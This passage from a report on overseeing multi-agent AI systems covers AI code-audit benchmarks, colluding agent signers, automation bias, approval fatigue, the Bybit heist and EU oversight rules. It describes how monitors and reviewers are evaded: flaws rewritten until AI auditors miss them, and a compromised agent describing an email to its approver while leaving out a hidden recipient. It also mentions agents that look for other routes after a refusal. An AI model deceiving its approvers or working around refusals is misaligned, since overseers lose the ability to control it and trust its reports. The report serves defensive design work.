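AI systems can also search code for flaws as human auditors do, without proving anything. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released a benchmark for this, EVMbench, in February 2026. It contains 120 flaws from 40 audits. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes its three parts. In the detection part, an agent reads a project's code and reports flaws, and another model judges how many of the known flaws the agent found. In the patching part, the agent must repair the code so that attacks fail but normal functions still work. In the exploitation part, the agent attacks contracts on a private test blockchain, and the scoring program checks whether money moved.

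*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on 541 real attacks across nine blockchains. The table gives the best score on each part of the two benchmarks. The EVMbench scores are the launch results listed in Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*.

| Task | EVMbench, February 2026 | CyberChainBench, June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Find the flaw | 45.6% | 37.5% |
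| Repair it | 41.5% | 23.4% |
| Exploit it | 72.2% | 43.7% |

The exploitation scores on EVMbench do not show that exploiting flaws is easier than finding them, because the exploitation test uses only 24 of the 120 flaws. The scores are rising quickly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench*, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, while GPT-5, released a little over six months earlier, scored 33.3%. Developers have released stronger models since June, so the best current systems probably do better than those in the table.

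The exact figures may be off. The flaws in EVMbench are public, so a model may have read about them in training, and OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, argues that four of the flaws labelled as severe are not exploitable. But some successes clearly do not come from memory. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on contracts that criminals had exploited after the models' training data ended, and the models developed attacks worth $4.6 million in total.

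Averages also hide large differences between types of flaw. In *Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, working as a coding agent, had F1 scores between 0 and 78 out of 100, depending on the type. The F1 score combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. An adversary could choose a type that AI auditors tend to miss.

The flaws in the benchmarks are mostly honest mistakes. An adversary would try to hide a flaw, and could use the same AI systems to test whether it was still detectable. For example, an adversary with a corrupt Codification Agent could rewrite a back door until several AI auditors missed it. Repeated testing could be cheap, since the best agent in CyberChainBench spent an average of only $2.39 on each attack.

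How designers respond to a detected flaw also affects whether an attack succeeds. Suppose an AI auditor has a 45.6% chance of finding each planted flaw, independently of the others. If the designers only repair the flaws it finds, an adversary who plants three has a 91% chance that at least one survives. If they instead abandon the contract as soon as the auditor finds one, the adversary succeeds only when the auditor misses all three, which has a 16% chance of happening. A flaw that looks deliberate should therefore stop the whole session.

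AI auditors could thus help protect against M5, M7 and M8, which AgentCity's automated steps miss. They would help much less with the web-page job that deletes criticism of a company, because the contract does what its specification requires and its code may contain no flaw. An AI auditor might still question the extra task if it could read the client's original request for three tasks, but that request would have to reach it without passing through the two colluding signers. Neither EVMbench nor CyberChainBench measures how well AI systems compare a contract with a client's request.

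## What human review can catch

If an AgentCity contract contains an extra task, a human reviewer can phone the client and ask whether it belongs there. The reviewer is outside the agents' trust domain and can look for evidence that is not in the record.

Suppose an accountant on the payments desk must release every order that agents A and B have signed. A thief with the administrator password for both agents would not control the accountant. Instructions hidden in an email would not either, although a convincing forged notice might fool the accountant. The accountant can also ask questions that nobody programmed, such as why a supplier moved its account abroad a week before its largest invoice was due, and call the supplier to find out.

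Designers often assume that reviewers will do this reliably. The available measurements suggest that they often don't.

### What AgentCity expects of its reviewers

Ruan and Zhang say that if one adversary controls both signers, AgentCity's integrity "degrades to human adjudicator vigilance". Before the contract goes live, an adjudicator can read every message from the session. In the Codification Audit, the adjudicator also sees the bytecode and the results of the automated checks.

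The table gives Ruan and Zhang's estimates of how often this review would catch the four classes of fault that the automated steps miss.

| Class | Estimated detection rate | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---|
| M5: hidden logic | 30–50% | The reviewer has to reconstruct the program from bytecode, and training does not cover deliberate disguise |
| M6: skewed setting | 40–60% | The values are visible, but the reviewer has to see whom they benefit |
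| M7: runaway loop | 20–40% | Finding it takes specialised tools |
| M8: badly ordered payment | 40–60% | The pattern is well known and part of the training |

These figures are guesses. Ruan and Zhang have not tested any reviewers, and their planned experiment uses a simulated adjudicator that follows fixed rules, so it will not measure human performance either. They require adjudicators to have a bachelor's degree in computer science and ten hours of training, but consider this preparation too little for M5 and M7. For high-risk jobs, they recommend adding an outside professional auditor. They estimate that if both the Codification Agent and its compiler are corrupt, hidden logic would survive the whole audit 50% to 70% of the time, which they call unacceptable for critical infrastructure.

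The estimates also cover only faults in the contract's settings and code, but colluding signers can put the harm in the plan. A reviewer might be better at catching harm there, because someone who knows the client requested three tasks can notice a fourth without being able to read bytecode. Nobody has estimated or measured how often reviewers would notice.

Human review of the contract is mandatory only for high-risk jobs. In any other job, M5 to M8 can get past the automated steps without a person looking for them. AgentCity's example of classifying web pages appears not to be high-risk, because its tasks carry the deposits for low and medium risk. A person approves the final report in that example, but the report could look complete even with the criticism of one company removed.

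Suppose one job in five is high-risk and so must be reviewed, and reviewers catch 40% of the hidden flaws in the jobs they review. If an adversary planted flaws in jobs at random, review would catch 8% of them. An adversary who avoided high-risk jobs, or had the signers label a dangerous job as low-risk, would face no mandatory review.

Adding a reviewer helps less than one might expect. If two reviewers each catch 40% of flaws and their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

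$$(1 - 0.4)^2 = 0.36.$$

If reviewers with ten hours of training missed flaws independently, it would take six of them to bring the share of flaws that they all miss below 5%. But people with the same training are likely to overlook the same things. If the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.5, by the measure that He and Yu use for AI validators, 48% of flaws get past both reviewers. AgentCity's outline of the audit appears to require only one adjudicator's signature.

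### Twelve and a half hours for one job

Ruan and Zhang themselves show why a person cannot check everything. They imagine a job that uses 50 small programs, each connected to three others on average, which makes 150 connections, or bindings. An auditor who spends five minutes on each needs

$$150 \times 5 = 750 \text{ minutes} = 12.5 \text{ hours}.$$

Four such jobs running at once would take 50 hours to audit but might finish in under two, so the company would need at least 25 auditors to keep up. If half the programs belong to another organisation, an auditor may also be unable to see how they connect.

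AgentCity proposes recording all the connections on a public blockchain. Auditors could then see the missing half, but they could not read the connections any faster, and the programs' internal workings would stay hidden. The figure of five minutes per connection is an assumption, and a good display might reduce it. Auditors could also check only the most dangerous connections if they had a reliable way to identify them.

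The default settings appear to allow much less time. After the Codification Agent sends out the specification, the two signers have five minutes to approve it before the session fails. The Codification Audit, including any human review, has to happen before they approve. The designers may intend the clock to stop during the review. If it doesn't, a reviewer has five minutes to do work that could take half a day or more.

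### When the reviewers fail as well

If an adversary controls both signers and also corrupts the adjudicators, the design has no defence, and the software carries out the harmful contract exactly as written. Ruan and Zhang call this the "Byzantine failure ceiling".

The AgentCity paper concludes that its system needs at least one honest branch among legislation, execution and adjudication. This is slightly too optimistic, because an honest execution branch enforces whatever contract it receives. If a harmful plan passes the automated checks, only an honest signer or an honest reviewer can stop it.

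The design can fail even if no adjudicator is corrupt. Ruan and Zhang assume that enough adjudicators make competent decisions in good faith, and warn that otherwise review becomes a rubber stamp. A tired adjudicator who approves everything helps the adversary as much as a bribed one, and the adversary pays nothing, so the high cost of bribery that Ruan and Zhang calculate does not prevent this failure.

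### Automation bias and planted flaws

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for themselves. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them when they needed to respond. When the aid failed to give an alert, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. Both groups could see the correct information on the instruments.

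In a follow-up experiment in 2000, crews of two were just as likely as individuals to miss an event that the computer had failed to report, or to follow a wrong instruction from it. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

Experience helps reviewers catch errors to some extent. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, about 80% of the ratings were correct, whatever the radiologist's experience. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for the least experienced radiologists and 46% for the most experienced.

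Reviewers of AgentCity's contracts would also be tempted to rely on the automated checks, because they see the results beside the bytecode. An adversary who chooses a fault that the checks miss can expect those results to reassure the reviewers.

People also miss flaws in code even when no one gives them misleading advice. In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and more experienced developers did not necessarily do better. In a 2021 experiment by Larissa Braz and colleagues, 146 people reviewed code with a common flaw in how it handled input. Sixty could not find the flaw even after the researchers warned them it was there.

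In another experiment by Braz and colleagues, published in 2022, reviewers were far more likely to find a flaw when asked to focus on security. Giving them a checklist as well brought no significant further improvement. A reviewer asked to look for signs that the signers are colluding may therefore catch more than one asked to approve the contract. However, these studies used ordinary programming mistakes in readable source code, and a back door deliberately hidden in bytecode should be harder to find.

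### How often people approve what agents ask

Coding agents provide the most data on human approval because they often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how repeatedly clicking to approve requests leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may look more closely at plans, or they may disagree more often about how to do the work than about a single command.

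A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated checker, blocked 89% of the same commands.

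| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Automated checker blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated checker allowed | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row matters most to anyone considering adding a human reviewer to an automated check. The checker missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the checker's, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands the checker missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

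Anthropic sells the automated alternative and published these results when making it the default. The testers were working on code they did not own, so they had less to lose than a company's own staff. Even so, 13.6% is well below the lowest of AgentCity's estimates, even though the danger was meant to be obvious. The comparison is rough, because AgentCity's reviewers would examine one contract, while the testers clicked through many requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

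Many users avoid permission requests altogether, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do, and some cases involved both. For example, a request to run a short installation script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only failures, they do not show how often review succeeds.

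*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, rather than growing trust. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents that found users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and accepting an automated review they cannot inspect.

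Designs that hand difficult cases to people are sensitive to how well those people handle them. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 496 policies for deciding which cases an AI agent should handle and which should go to a human. The main analysis assumed a success rate for human review. Lowering that assumed rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the policies met the reliability target only by sending every case to a person.

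### Three signers and one interface at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever, according to *Behind the Bybit crypto theft* in Communications of the ACM. Several employees had to approve payments from the wallet that held the money, but the thieves did not have to steal those employees' keys or bribe them.

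The employees all used an interface from another company, Safe{Wallet}. Earlier that month, the attackers had tricked one of Safe{Wallet}'s developers and gained access to his computer, as Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes. There they stole temporary access credentials that got them past the company's extra login checks and into its cloud account, and then they changed the interface's code. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the bybit hack*, the altered version worked normally except when Bybit was about to carry out a transaction.

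Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, but the transaction gave attackers control of the wallet. CertiK's *Bybit incident technical analysis* reports that the attackers obtained three valid signatures on a transaction that replaced the wallet's smart contract with a malicious one.

This is the earlier case of two people relying on one screen, except that three people now rely on it. Asking a colleague would not have helped, because they would have described the same routine transfer.

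The interface sent the real transaction to the signers' Ledger devices, which keep a key secret and have their own screens. Such a device can reveal that the interface is displaying a false transaction, but only if it shows the real one in a form the signer can understand. For a complicated smart contract, it may show only raw data or a hash. A separate program that translated the transaction into plain language could have warned the signers that they were about to replace the wallet's contract, provided the attackers did not control that program too.

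### Who writes the request for approval

An agent that needs approval often writes the description that its approver reads. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested how much this matters by giving 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones to 15 language models acting as approvers. Each model saw either the agent's own description or a display that a separate, trusted program had generated from the actual command.

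In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to a manager. The compromised agent also copied an outsider on the email and left this out of its description. All 15 models approved the request when they read the agent's description and refused it when they saw the trusted display. Across all the harmful requests, the models caught 30% from the description and 98% from the trusted display.

The trusted display also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they were given the description. Most of these refusals occurred because the test emails contained placeholder text instead of a real report. Without them, the figure would have been about 2%.

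These results are about language models, and Kodathala and colleagues say they have no data on people. Part of the lesson should also apply to people, because no approver can find a hidden recipient in a description that omits it. But the experiment does not show that people would read the trusted display. In a simulation, an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was shown let through 54% of attacks, even with the trusted display beside it. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

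The volume of requests also remained a problem. When a simulated agent kept sending requests, at least one harmful request got through 45% to 60% of the time, even with limits on how many it could send. The rate varied with how often a person was assumed to overlook something. The researchers also examined the approval features of ten widely used agent frameworks. They could test for request limits in seven, and none of those limited the number of requests within a single run. They could test whether an action could change after someone had approved it in eight, and in four of those it could.

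Asking a person to confirm on a separate phone brought no measurable benefit in these experiments. But the researchers didn't test the attack that Bybit's signers faced, in which the attacker tampers with the main computer's display, so the phone had no false display to correct.

### The EU's rule on two people

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as hiring and assessing creditworthiness, and some safety components of products. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, and they should remain aware of automation bias.

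Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a two-person rule for one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate.

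Requiring separate verification is stricter than requiring two signatures. But one of the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret the law, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the same recital, automatic records of the two verifications may be sufficient. Two officers looking at the same image on the same screen could therefore probably comply, even though one faulty display could mislead both.

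The rule does not apply yet. High-risk obligations were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments it published on 24 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The rules for the listed uses, which include remote biometric identification, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The rules for systems built into products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. Article 14 would probably not cover agents that pay a company's suppliers, because paying invoices is not one of the listed uses.

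### What an independent reviewer needs

A reviewer on the payments desk needs evidence that neither agent supplied. The accountant should phone the supplier on a number from an old contract, not one from the latest notice. In AgentCity, the reviewer should get the request directly from the client, not from the session's record.

The display also has to be outside the agents' control and show what the action will do in terms the reviewer understands. "Pay 48,000 euros to an account we have never used" is more useful than a string of code or the agent's explanation of why the payment is urgent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that previewing an action's effects leads to closer review and better decisions, but has not yet tested this.

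Reviewers need enough time for each decision, which usually means giving them fewer decisions. Suppose the company makes 200 payments a day, and four go to new or changed accounts. At five minutes a call, the accountant would need nearly 17 hours to phone about every payment, but only 20 minutes to phone about those four. Checking only those four would miss other kinds of fraud, such as an inflated invoice from a genuine supplier. The program that selects the payments should compare each order with a list of known accounts, and the agents should not be able to edit that list. Otherwise, an adversary could avoid review by labelling a payment as routine.

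*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long each decision takes. When requests exceed the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. AgentCity pays some reviewers for each review to encourage them to work promptly, but this also rewards a reviewer who approves everything quickly.

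A company can test reviewers' competence instead of inferring it from a degree. *Risks and Controls* suggests slipping known bad requests into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The company would need to plant a fair number of requests to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 20, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. With 40 caught out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. The planted requests should include misleading displays and plausible but harmful plans, as well as obvious mistakes.

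Finally, a reviewer must be able to refuse an action and have the refusal enforced. AgentCity handles part of this well by eventually treating a missing reply as failure rather than consent when a task's output needs human approval. But agents often look for another way to finish a task after a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests and could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit as it tried a different approach. If the accountant refuses the payment to the new account, the company should block all further payments to that account until someone has spoken to the supplier. The accountant also needs a manager who will accept a late payment, because a reviewer who gets into trouble for every delay will soon stop holding payments back.
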